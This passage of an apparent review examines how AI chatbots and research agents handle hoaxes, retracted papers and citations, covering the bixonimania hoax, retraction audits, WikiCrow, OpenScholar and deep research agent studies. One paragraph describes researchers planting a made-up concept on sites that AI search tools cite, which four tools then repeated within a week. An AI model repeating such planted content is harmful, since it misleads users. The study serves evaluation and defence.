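Training data is an unlikely source of these answers, because the word had been online for only a few weeks and developers usually stop collecting data months before they release a model. The preprints are also an unlikely source, since the first one appeared only four days before the end of April. Gemini's answer mentioned blue light, which nothing in the name "bixonimania" suggests, so it probably came from a search that found the blog posts. Copilot's answer contains no such detail, so Copilot might have given the same answer for any invented name.

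To rule this out, the team would have needed a control, such as a second invented disease that it never published. The team also seems to have prompted the chatbots without a fixed set of questions. The case therefore shows that chatbots sometimes repeated an obvious hoax, but not how often they did.

Osmanovic Thunström believes the *Cureus* paper made the models more likely to treat bixonimania as real. This is plausible, since when Tay asked ChatGPT about a non-existent education paper, it similarly relied on a page that cited the paper. But nobody compared the chatbots' answers before and after the *Cureus* paper appeared. By March 2026 the models could have picked up the hoax from training or from search, so the source of ChatGPT's conflicting answers is unclear.

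A better experiment would publish some invented diseases and keep others secret. Researchers would ask the same questions about all of them before and after publication, with search switched on and off. False answers about the secret diseases would show how often a model accepts the question's premise. If false answers increased after publication only with search on, retrieval would be responsible. If they also increased with search off in a newly trained model, that would point to training.

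A more recent test gives better evidence about retrieval. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. That is too fast for retraining, so the tools must have found it by searching. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect, possibly because an invented term has no competing pages, whereas a page with a false claim about a common disease would have to outrank thousands of genuine pages.

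### Nine free tools and fifteen retracted articles

Retracted articles are easier to study than hoaxes because a journal has already declared them unreliable. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited articles on a Retraction Watch list of retracted papers, and the five that journals had retracted most recently before 23 May 2025. One of the 15 was Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the scare about vaccines and autism.

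For each article, the researchers asked every tool for five things:

1. an overview of publications on the article's keywords
2. relevant articles on the same keywords
3. a summary of the article, identified by title and authors
4. whether it had been retracted
5. why it had been retracted

The researchers made each request twice and rated every answer as right or wrong. Vague words such as "controversial" did not count as a warning. The main outcome was the number of articles for which a tool gave five correct answers. They also counted how often the first two answers included the retracted article without a warning, and how often the rating changed when they repeated a request.

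| Tool | All five answers correct | In overview without a warning | Rating changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 75 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 12 of 75 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 2 of 75 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 12 of 75 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 17 of 75 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 8 of 75 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 75 |
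| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 8 of 75 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 19 of 75 |

Across all nine tools, the retracted article appeared without a warning in 43 of 135 cases (32%). Cases where a tool never found the article also counted as correct, so among the cases where a tool did find it, the share without a warning is at least 32% and probably higher.

The last three tools in the table are made for research, yet none of them got all five answers right for any article. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that these tools rely on databases that don't pick up new retractions. But the main outcome is strict, since a tool fails on an article if even one of its five answers is vague. In the overviews, ScienceOS and Consensus did no worse than Claude and Perplexity. OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, got all five answers right for 2 of 13 articles, according to an earlier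 version of the paper.

### Academic tools and paid models

An MIT Technology Review article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, describes a test with 21 retracted papers. Consensus cited 18 of them, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including Retraction Watch, and in August 2025 it cited only five of the same papers. Labenbacher and colleagues list their version of Consensus as July 2025, so their results may not reflect this change.

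In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested how tools handle two retracted papers from 2020, a widely criticized study of mentoring and a paper whose retraction had attracted almost no attention. Ai2 ScholarQA mentioned the first retraction but missed the second. Tay suspects that it relied on criticism in other articles, which the obscure paper hadn't received. OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents flagged both because they search the open web and found a Retraction Watch post. Two papers are not enough to estimate error rates, but the result suggests that searching the open web can catch retractions that an academic database misses.

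Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, used a larger sample of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question of the form "Which study concludes that ...?", so naming the retracted paper was correct as long as the model also gave a warning. ChatGPT-4o used a retracted paper in 74 answers and gave no warning in 28 of them (38%). Grok 3 used one in 69 answers and gave no warning in 37 (54%). DeepSeek used a retracted paper in only one answer but invented references in 82. None of the models wrongly called any of 20 other papers retracted.

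*Dead Science Walking* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do research, cites this study as evidence that the three models used 84 of the 93 articles. That figure counts articles used by at least one of the models, so readers can't tell from it that DeepSeek used only one article. The paper's sentence also leaves out that ChatGPT-4o usually warned the user.

The problem persisted as of October 2026. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. ChatGPT recommended a peer-reviewed study by the food researcher Brian Wansink but did not mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. This is only one answer, and there seems to be no large test of the newest paid models.

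### What models know without searching

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three models that could not search the web. He gave them the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile articles retracted before October 2023 and asked whether each had been retracted. The models said yes for only 12% to 18% of the articles, and the reasons they gave were often wrong.

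The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Thelwall also gave them the full texts of 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, and 55 of about 49,000 usable answers wrongly described the article as retracted. The collection accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED" at the start of the title. The models recognized these as retracted in eight of nine cases, so they could usually report a retraction if the text they were given mentioned it.

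However, Thelwall had asked directly about retractions, and most users don't. In an earlier study, described in the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*, he and his colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise problematic studies 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

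A model can't make up for this by judging the paper itself. When Thelwall asked his three models whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, they flagged most articles in every journal, and one flagged almost all of them.

### Retracted trials in human reviews

People who write systematic reviews also use retracted studies, although they are supposed to check their sources carefully. In the BMJ study *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) searched for systematic reviews that had included data from any of 1,330 retracted randomized trials. They found 847 such reviews, which had used 312 of the trials.

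Most of these reviewers could not have known about the retractions, but 324 of the reviews (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included.

The researchers recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses from these reviews without the retracted trials. The effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, for example from benefit to harm, and statistical significance changed in 16.0%. In one comparison of two anti-nausea drugs, 16 of the 19 trials had been retracted. With all 19 included, nausea was 36% more common with one drug than the other. The three trials that were not retracted showed no clear difference.

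In 68 of the reviews, removing the retracted trials substantially changed at least one result. Xu and colleagues found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from these reviews. Their advice isn't necessarily wrong, because they may have used other results from the same reviews. For instance, the guideline that cited the nausea review did not use the comparison above.

We can't tell from these numbers whether people or chatbots handle retracted work better. Xu and colleagues looked only at reviews that had included a retracted trial, so we don't know how many reviewers noticed a retraction and left the trial out. A fair test would give reviewers and AI tools the same studies, some of them retracted, and count how many of the retracted ones each used without a warning.

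A retrieval-equipped model has the advantage of being able to check a source's status on the day someone asks a question. A published review stays as it is unless somebody corrects it, and most of these reviews remained uncorrected. But if a model cites one of them, it passes on the retracted data without mentioning the trial.

### How a retraction notice gets lost

Several things have to go right before someone who asks a chatbot about velorast learns that the journal has retracted the trial.

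First, the publisher has to announce the retraction in a form that other databases can use. Journals often publish the notice as a separate document, as *Cureus* did. They may also add "RETRACTED" to the title of the original article, but some copies lack the label.

The index then has to connect the notice to the article. Undermind, one of the academic search tools in Tay's test, flagged the obscure paper but missed the famous one, because only the obscure paper's record had "RETRACTED" in the title.

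Old copies are another problem. One text version of the *Cureus* paper still contains the sentence about bixonimania and doesn't mention the retraction. A PDF downloaded before a retraction doesn't change either. Many PDFs have a "Check for updates" button that links to the paper's current status, but a program that only extracts the text won't follow the link.

The model may not receive a retraction warning even if the index contains one, because the warning is often stored separately from the article's text and the system may send only the text. In Tay's tests, the search tools Scite and Primo had the correct status in their records but still summarized a retracted paper without a warning.

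Finally, the model has to mention the retraction in its answer. Tay uploaded a PDF with a large "RETRACTED" stamp to ChatGPT and Gemini and asked for a summary. Neither mentioned the retraction. The software may have lost the stamp when it extracted the text, or the models may have left out the retraction because Tay hadn't asked about it.

### What a status check would catch

Most of these problems have a simple solution. After the search, ordinary code can look up each document's DOI in the free Retraction Watch database. For an uploaded PDF, the code would first have to find the DOI in the text. Because the check runs when the user asks the question, it works even if the index or the stored copy is out of date.

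The system can then remove the retracted paper or label it. Tay recommends removing retracted papers by default, with an option to include them for users who need them. When one is included, code should add the label to the citation and give the model the retraction notice. Labenbacher and colleagues think labels make more sense for general chatbots, since people may have good reasons to ask about a retracted study. Even if a paper is removed, the model can still repeat its claims from parametric memory or from a news article.

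*Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for how well a system handles retracted work:

*R* = 1 − *U* / max(1, *C*)

Here *C* is the number of citations that support a claim, and *U* is the number of retracted papers cited as support without a warning. If an answer had 20 such citations and one was to a retracted paper, with no warning, it would score 0.95. Citing a paper to discuss its retraction doesn't lower the score.

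Most systems would score close to 1 on ordinary questions because retracted papers are rare. In Thelwall's collection, about one article in 11,000 had been retracted. But retractions can cluster in particular topics, as the nausea trials show, so the score is most useful there.

A status check would have caught the Wansink paper, but it would have caught the *Cureus* paper only from 30 March 2026 onwards, not during the 16 months before. For the retracted trials in the BMJ study, the median time from publication to retraction was 21 months. The check would also have missed the preprints while they were online without a warning, and the bixonimania blog posts, which have no journal to retract them.

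Reviews that include retracted trials would pass the check too, unless the system also looked up the studies in their reference lists. Looking these up would be slower, but it could be worthwhile for medical questions.

A retraction also doesn't mean everything in a paper is wrong. According to its notice, *Cureus* retracted the paper because of three references, not because of the data on 250 patients. About 29% of the retracted trials in the BMJ study had no recorded problem with their data. So a system should tell the user why the journal retracted the paper, if the notice gives a reason.

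## Retrieval systems compared with human writers

A model that screens out retracted papers can still misstate sound ones. To find out whether models do this more often than people, researchers have to grade machine and human texts on the same topics by the same rules. Two groups of developers have made such comparisons with their own systems. FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, compared its WikiCrow with Wikipedia in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington compared their OpenScholar with expert researchers in a study *Nature* published in February 2026.

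### How WikiCrow writes an article

WikiCrow writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. It asks PaperQA2, FutureHouse's retrieval agent, about a gene's structure, function, interactions and role in disease, and turns each answer into a section. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how the agent handles such a question:

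1. It writes a keyword query, collects about a dozen papers and splits their texts into passages.
2. A search by meaning picks the 25 passages closest to the question.
3. A language model reads each passage separately, summarizes whatever bears on the question, and scores the passage's relevance out of 10.
4. The highest-scoring summaries, usually 15, go to a model that writes the section. It may cite only the sources of these summaries.

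The agent can also search again with new keywords, or look up papers that cite a high-scoring source or appear in its reference list.

The third step shortens a passage of about 2,250 tokens to between 200 and 400, so the agent can consider many more papers. Skarlinski and colleagues tested the step on 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Without the summaries and scores, PaperQA2 answered significantly fewer questions correctly. The step also needs a capable model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote the summaries, PaperQA2 did worse than with no summaries.

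The team did not repeat this test on the gene articles, so the effect on citations is unknown. Summarizing could also cause errors, because the model that writes the article receives only the summaries and can't restore a condition that one of them leaves out. The prompt includes a warning that the summaries may contain inaccuracies.

### What the graders found

FutureHouse started with 300 genes that had full Wikipedia articles and sampled 500 statements, which came from 240 of the articles. WikiCrow then wrote articles on those 240 genes, and the team paired each Wikipedia statement with a random WikiCrow statement about the same gene. To hide where a statement came from, they removed the formatting and replaced the references with random numbers.

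Four outside experts received the statements in shuffled order and graded 375 of them. They checked whether each statement cited published literature and was correct according to it. They set aside 35 as not applicable, for example because they couldn't open the source.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that counted | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 142 (83.0%) | 104 (61.5%) |
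| Cited but unsupported | 23 (13.5%) | 42 (24.9%) |
| Uncited | 6 (3.5%) | 23 (13.6%) |
| Citation precision (supported share of cited statements) | 86.1% | 71.2% |

The "cited and supported" row is close to what other studies call citation recall, so WikiCrow did better on both recall and precision. The gap in precision is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 24 points if the statements are independent.

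The developers themselves then sorted the unsupported statements by type of error. In a reasoning error, the statement contradicts its sources, goes beyond them, or has no support in any of them. WikiCrow had 12 of these and Wikipedia had 26. In an attribution error, another source in the article probably supports the statement, or the citation is too broad, such as a link to a database's front page. WikiCrow had 10 of these and Wikipedia had 16. The one remaining WikiCrow case was a trivial statement. The difference in attribution errors could easily be chance, and the sample is too small to show whether the two are equally good at placing citations.

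At least two people graded 40 of the statements, and they agreed on 31. If these 40 had the same mix of grades as the rest, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.5, well below the average of 0.73 in the medical studies. This disagreement makes the exact percentages uncertain, but random mistakes by blinded graders are more likely to hide a difference between two texts than to create one.

### What counted as one error

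A graded statement could contain several sentences, and one unsupported sentence was enough to fail it, which makes error rates look high. If 9% of sentences are wrong and the errors are independent, about 25% of three-sentence statements will contain an error.

The rule may also have favored WikiCrow. The team split WikiCrow's text into statements at each citation or paragraph break, and the paper's sample article has a citation every one to three sentences. If Wikipedia's statements were longer, each had more chances to fail.

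An earlier comparison favored Wikipedia. FutureHouse reported on its *WikiCrow* page that the first version of the system, released in 2023, made incorrect inferences or statements about 9% of the time. It reported on its *PaperQA2* page that those first articles were less accurate on average than Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's error rate in that test was therefore presumably below 9%, compared with 25% in the later one. Skarlinski and colleagues explain that the first test used only single sentences with one source, did not compare the same genes, and had no blinded outside graders. The later test is better, but the size of the change shows how strongly the measured human error rate depends on the method.

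Other rules were lenient. Graders accepted a sentence without direct support if an undergraduate in biology would know it. In *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer (2024) considers this rule more liberal than Wikipedia's own standard. Bayer still finds the result remarkable, given the reputation of language models, and credits the team with publishing its data and the graders' ratings. But the released code lacks the search of full-text papers that WikiCrow used, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the system.

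Wikipedia is also a weak stand-in for expert writing. Volunteers write it, and Bayer notes that the group of editors who looked after its gene articles is inactive. WikiCrow's rate of 14% unsupported among cited statements can't be compared directly with the 17% of wrong quotations in medical journals, because the two figures use different units and rules. The study supports only the claim that, on well-studied genes, a specialized agent from 2024 misstated its sources less often than Wikipedia did.

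### How OpenScholar checks its own answers

OpenScholar answers broad questions about the scientific literature, such as how to cool the motion of levitated nanoparticles. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the system searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers. In *OpenScholar*, the preprint of the *Nature* paper, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested the system on an earlier version of this collection, which ended in January 2023.

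The system splits papers into blocks of 250 words. It combines the blocks closest to the question with results from Semantic Scholar and a web search, re-ranks everything, and passes the best ten passages to a language model. The model then works in a loop:

1. It writes a draft with citations to the passages.
2. It writes up to three comments on its own draft, for example that the answer covers only one type of experiment.
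3. If a comment points to missing content, it also writes a new query, and the system retrieves more passages.
4. It revises the draft for each comment in turn.
5. It checks whether every claim that needs a source has support in the passages, and adds citations where they are missing.

The last step is a form of post-hoc citation, so it can improve support but not faithfulness.

Asai and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and scored the citations in answers to 100 computer science questions by F1, the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall. When GPT-4o wrote the answers, F1 was 39.5 with every part in place, 31.0 without self-criticism and 30.6 without the final citation check. A much smaller model that the team had trained for the task scored 47.9. It lost about four points without the citation check but gained two without self-criticism. Removing the re-ranking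 lowered both scores most, to 22.9 for GPT-4o and 28.2 for the smaller model. Choosing the right passages therefore mattered more for citations than self-criticism did.

### What "on par with human experts" rests on

The preprint's abstract says that OpenScholar's citation accuracy is "on par with human experts". The comparison uses 108 questions from ScholarQABench, the team's own set of test questions. Doctoral students and researchers wrote the questions and answered them with citations, without help from language models. Each answer took them 56 minutes on average. They also had to copy the supporting paragraph for each citation.

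A small language model trained for the task, rather than a person, graded these citations for support. It compared each sentence with the text of its source and classified the source as supporting the sentence, contradicting it, or doing neither. Asai and colleagues counted recall by sentence. For precision, they checked whether each citation supported its sentence and whether the other citations would be enough without it. The table also shows how often other experts preferred a system's answer to the human one.

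| Answers by | Words | Citations per answer | Precision | Recall | Preferred to the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4% | 41.5% | |
| OpenScholar, small model | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5% | 43.2% | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0% | 37.1% | 70% |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1% | 42.2% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 281 | 3.8 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 32% |

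"On par" describes the small model, which scored within two points of the experts. The version with GPT-4o scored four to six points behind. PaperQA2, which the team had to rebuild using only open-access papers, scored higher than the experts on precision.

The human scores are surprisingly low. Taken literally, they mean that more than half of the experts' citations did not support the claims they were cited for, although the experts had copied out a supporting paragraph for each one. Asai and colleagues suspect that their measures are too strict, because a sentence without a citation often relies on the citation in the next sentence.

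A scorer that makes many mistakes can also make two writers look more alike than they are. Let *t* be the true share of citations that support their sentence, *s* the share of good citations that the scorer accepts, and *f* the share of bad ones that it accepts. Then

measured precision = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *t*

If the scorer accepts half of the good citations and a tenth of the bad ones, a writer with a true precision of 90% scores 46%, and one with 80% scores 42%. A real gap of ten points shrinks to four. The study doesn't report the scorer's acceptance rates for these answers, so similar scores are weak evidence of similar accuracy.

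Automatic scorers can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers rechecked 80 claims that a newer judge model had graded. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had called a claim fully supported and the researchers had not. A tie between machine and human citations would be more convincing if people had graded both.

### The contrast with GPT-4o

The gap between OpenScholar and GPT-4o without retrieval is far too large for scoring problems to explain. GPT-4o had to name papers from memory, and the team then looked up the titles. According to the preprint's abstract, GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations. The detailed results give higher figures, 78.7% in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. OpenScholar invented none, because it can cite only passages it has retrieved.

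Most of the improvement came from retrieval. On the 108 expert questions, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.7 to 31.5 when it received passages from the collection, and to 37.5 with the rest of OpenScholar's process. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4o needs sources, but not that OpenScholar cites better than current chatbots with search. In cardiology, Di Febo and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 with live search invented no references in lists of up to ten.

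### Preferred answers and accurate citations

Sixteen experts compared the systems' answers with the human ones, and none judged answers to their own questions. They preferred the small model's answers in 51% of cases and the human answers in 37%, with the rest tied. When GPT-4o wrote OpenScholar's answers, the experts preferred them in 70% of cases and the human answers in 23%. According to a Nature Asia press release (2026), OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the expert-written ones in roughly 50% to 70% of cases.

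These preferences are weak evidence of citation quality. Experts preferred the version of OpenScholar with the lower citation scores. They also preferred GPT-4o without retrieval to the human answer in almost a third of cases, although almost none of its citations were valid. The experts rated coverage, relevance, organization and usefulness, while the scorer measured citation precision and recall separately. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have paid more attention to the writing than to factual accuracy. In a sample of 59 written explanations, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations, usually to say that a cited paper was outdated or not the most important one.

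Length might explain some of the preference, since the machine answers were at least twice as long. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives larger figures from the published paper, with averages of 1,447 and 706 words for OpenScholar and 424 for people. But when the team had GPT-4o shorten 50 answers to about 333 words, experts still preferred them or called it a tie in 75% of cases, so content probably mattered more than length. Nobody reports whether the shortened answers still matched their citations.

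A reader who chooses a research tool by how complete and useful its answers seem could easily pick the one that misstates its sources more often.

### When the cited source is wrong

Neither study can detect laundering. FutureHouse told its graders to judge whether a statement was correct "as cited", not whether it was true. OpenScholar's scorer likewise compared sentences only with the cited text.

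Both systems also take a paper's popularity into account. OpenScholar ranks its results from Semantic Scholar by citation count and adds citation counts to its relevance scores. PaperQA2 gives each paper's citation count and journal to the model that writes the summaries. This may keep out poor sources, but in the amyloid literature it would have favored papers that were already widely cited.

FutureHouse's ContraCrow extracts the claims from a paper and has PaperQA2 search for evidence against each one. In 93 biology papers with about 35 claims each, it found an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper. Experts who read its reasoning agreed in 70% of the cases they checked. At that rate, about 1.6 of the contradictions per paper would hold up, or nearly 5% of the claims. Five experts who saw the same passages without the reasoning agreed with ContraCrow on only 60% of claims, but with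 one another on 76%.

A contradiction does not show which of two papers is wrong, so 5% is not an estimate of the share of false claims. But the figure suggests that even an agent that never misstates a source will often repeat claims that another paper disputes. The WikiCrow study did not include this kind of search for opposing evidence.

### Comparisons with newer models

WikiCrow and OpenScholar both relied on models from 2024. There seems to be no study in which people graded, side by side, how well citations by a 2026 model and by human authors support the claims they are attached to. The more recent comparisons with human writing measure which sources a system chooses.

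*Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) compared the reference lists of 250 computer science papers with equally long lists from an automated search. A judge model rated 51% of the human references as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the two best automated methods. But the judge model had only the title and abstract of each reference, which the automated methods also used to rank papers. Authors have good reasons to cite a standard algorithm or a piece of software whose abstract has nothing to do with their topic. The size of the gap also depends on the threshold, since another 38% of the human references were one grade below it.

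In the same study, human authors cited themselves or a direct co-author in 5.1% of cases, compared with about 2% for the best automated methods. This fits the earlier finding that models rarely cite a paper's own authors when helping to write it.

A comparison closer to WikiCrow's is between Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compared 1,000 articles from each site and found that academic sources made up about 2.7 times as large a share of citations in Wikipedia as in Grokipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) used Wikipedia editors' reliability ratings and found that 5.5% of Grokipedia articles cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia articles. Some of this gap is expected because the ratings reflect Wikipedia's own rules and Grokipedia's articles contain more citations.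 These results show that an AI encyclopedia can draw on worse sources than Wikipedia, which WikiCrow could not show because it draws on scientific papers. They don't measure how often either site misstates its sources.

*MagTrace* (2026) compared memory with retrieval by testing an agent that looks up the magnetic order of materials in the scientific literature. The citation score, which requires that a paper exists, is eligible and supports the claim, was 0.425 for a model answering from memory, 0.812 for one that searched once, and 0.867 for the full agent. Among real papers cited from memory, the abstract contradicted the claim in 17% of the cases that a judge model could check. A single search reduced this share to 5%, and the full agent's extra work did not reduce it further, leaving it at 7%.

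## Audits of deep research agents

A deep research agent has more chances to misstate a source than a system that looks up a single fact, because it combines dozens of pages into one long report. Methods for checking these reports grew out of audits of simpler AI search engines. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check answers from four such engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (citation precision). SourceCheckup, published in 2025 by Kevin Wu and colleagues, used a language model to check medical answers. About 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support in the cited sources, even with web search. *DeepTRACE*, by Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, extended such audits to deep research agents, with eight measures for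 answers, sources and citations.

### Fourteen models and three tests

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 language models as deep research agents. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. Ordinary software then split the reports into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. Every pair went through three tests:

1. Does the link open?
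2. Is the page about the same topic as the sentence? A judge model decides.
3. Does the page support the facts in the sentence, such as numbers and dates? A judge model decides this too.

For the 11 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the pairs passed the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. A reader who clicks on a citation will usually reach a page on the right topic, which Onweller and colleagues fear could create a false sense of trust. The 11 models' links also worked more often than those Rao and colleagues tested, 5% to 18% of which did not open.

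Three open models did worse, and produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions. The paper reports 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with that number and fit 30 or a multiple of 30. If there were 30, the 51% score for one open model, Pixtral Large, would come from five reports.

### What counted as a failed citation

Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, or about 800 words, for the relevance judge. They give no limit for the fact judge, but their pseudocode passes the same stored text to both judges. If the fact judge also received only 5,000 characters, it would have rejected correct claims from further down the page. In a trial report, 800 words might cover the abstract and introduction but not the table of results.

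The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a report explains in three sentences what insomnia is, why doctors want new drugs and how velorast works, then cites the trial for its result. The software pairs all four sentences with the trial. If the cited source contains only the result, the agent scores one out of four, although it cited the trial correctly. The rule makes sense when one source covers the whole passage, which Onweller and colleagues say is common in text written by language models.

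Sentences that combine sources are another problem, because the judge checks one citation at a time. If a sentence gives velorast's effect in adults from one trial and in teenagers from another, both citations would probably fail because neither trial supports the whole sentence, even though the two together do. This may have happened often. GPT-5.4's results cover 2,159 pairs, and the highest count of cited sentences that the paper mentions for any model is 1,272. If no model had more, GPT-5.4 averaged at least 1.7 citations per cited sentence.

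A claim-citation pair fails if the cited page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it, or leaves the judge uncertain, so a score of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were false. Onweller and colleagues don't say how many failures were contradictions. Their test is lenient in one respect, since a claim can pass if it is merely consistent with the page.

### The effect of more searching

Onweller and colleagues then varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make. The table shows the share of pairs that passed the fact check.

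| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues see this as evidence of information overload, in which the models still find good pages but mix up which facts came from which page.

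The size of the effect is doubtful. The paper gives no sample sizes for this test, and a report based on two tool calls can't cite many pages. The percentages in the first row could come from as few as 14 pairs for GPT-5.4 and 5 for Claude, which would give 95% confidence intervals of 49% to 95% and 28% to 99%.

GPT-5.4's low scores also don't match its 47.7% in the main test, where the models from the three large companies made 73 to 211 tool calls. With limits of 70 to 150 calls, GPT-5.4 scored only 17% to 37%. Claude's 54% in the main test is much closer to its 58% at the highest limits. So 17% is probably not typical of GPT-5.4.

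The scoring rules could also produce part of the decline. An agent that finds more sources is likely to write longer passages and combine more sources in one sentence, and the fact check penalizes both. To rule this out, researchers would have to hold report length constant and check each claim against all its citations together.

Other evidence suggests that more search results are of little use if the agent doesn't read them. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) raised the number of results per search from 5 to 20, and the results included 8.6 percentage points more of the relevant documents. But the agents opened those documents no more often, and their answers' accuracy hardly changed (+0.5 points, with a confidence interval of −5 to 6). *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measured citations, which the first study did not, for an agent small enough to run on a personal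 device. When the agent could see more of each source, the share of cited claims supported by their source rose from 45% to 58%.

An agent with limited room in its prompt can include many sources or long excerpts, but not both. That could explain a real decline in citation accuracy with more searching, even if the extra sources don't confuse the model. The safest conclusion from the table is that making more than about ten tool calls did not improve citation accuracy for either model.

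### A test for each agent in the chain

Most deep research systems consist of several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher shortens web pages, a researcher combines the results into notes, and a main agent, often called the orchestrator, writes the final report. An error in the report could come from any of them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find out which one.

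They compare each sentence an agent wrote with the text that this agent received, instead of with the original web pages. A judge model goes through these steps:

1. It finds all passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It removes the passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
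3. It looks for the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence repeats. If these are not enough, the sentence has insufficient citations.

A sentence that passes every step counts as correct. For velorast, the four errors might look like this:

| Error | What the agent received | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
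| Hallucination | Nine minutes, citing the trial | Nineteen minutes, citing the trial |
| Uncited input reliance | Nine minutes, with no source | Nine minutes, citing the trial |
| Uncited output | Nine minutes, citing the trial | Nine minutes, with no source |
| Insufficient citations | Nine minutes, citing the trial, and a list of side effects, citing a registry | Both facts, citing only the trial |

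The method traces an error in the final report backward, starting with the main agent. If the main agent's sentence doesn't match its input, the method attributes the error to that agent. Otherwise, it repeats the test on the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and continues until it finds a mismatch or reaches a web page.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this method to three leading open-source systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) using 20 questions. They also had people classify 50 sentences written by AI-Q's main agent. The method chose the same label as the human annotators for 76% of them.

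### One document or several

Agents that shortened a single document made few errors, but most agents that combined several documents made many. The table shows the share of sampled sentences or excerpts with an error.

| Task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy excerpts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
| Summarize one page | | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarize several pages | 62.0% | | |
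| Write research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft the report | | 61.6% | |
| Write or edit the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The systems use different models for different tasks, which could cause some of these differences. But TrajectoryKit uses the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every task, and its error rate still rises from 15% for one page to 50% for research notes. In MS-Agent, the weakest model summarizes single pages and makes the fewest errors.

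Single-page summaries also have an advantage in the scoring, since software records which page each one came from and the model can't attach the wrong source. That doesn't explain the gap, because about 92% of the errors in MS-Agent's research notes were hallucinations. Roughly 43% of the sampled sentences therefore contained something their input didn't support.

### Where the errors in the final report began

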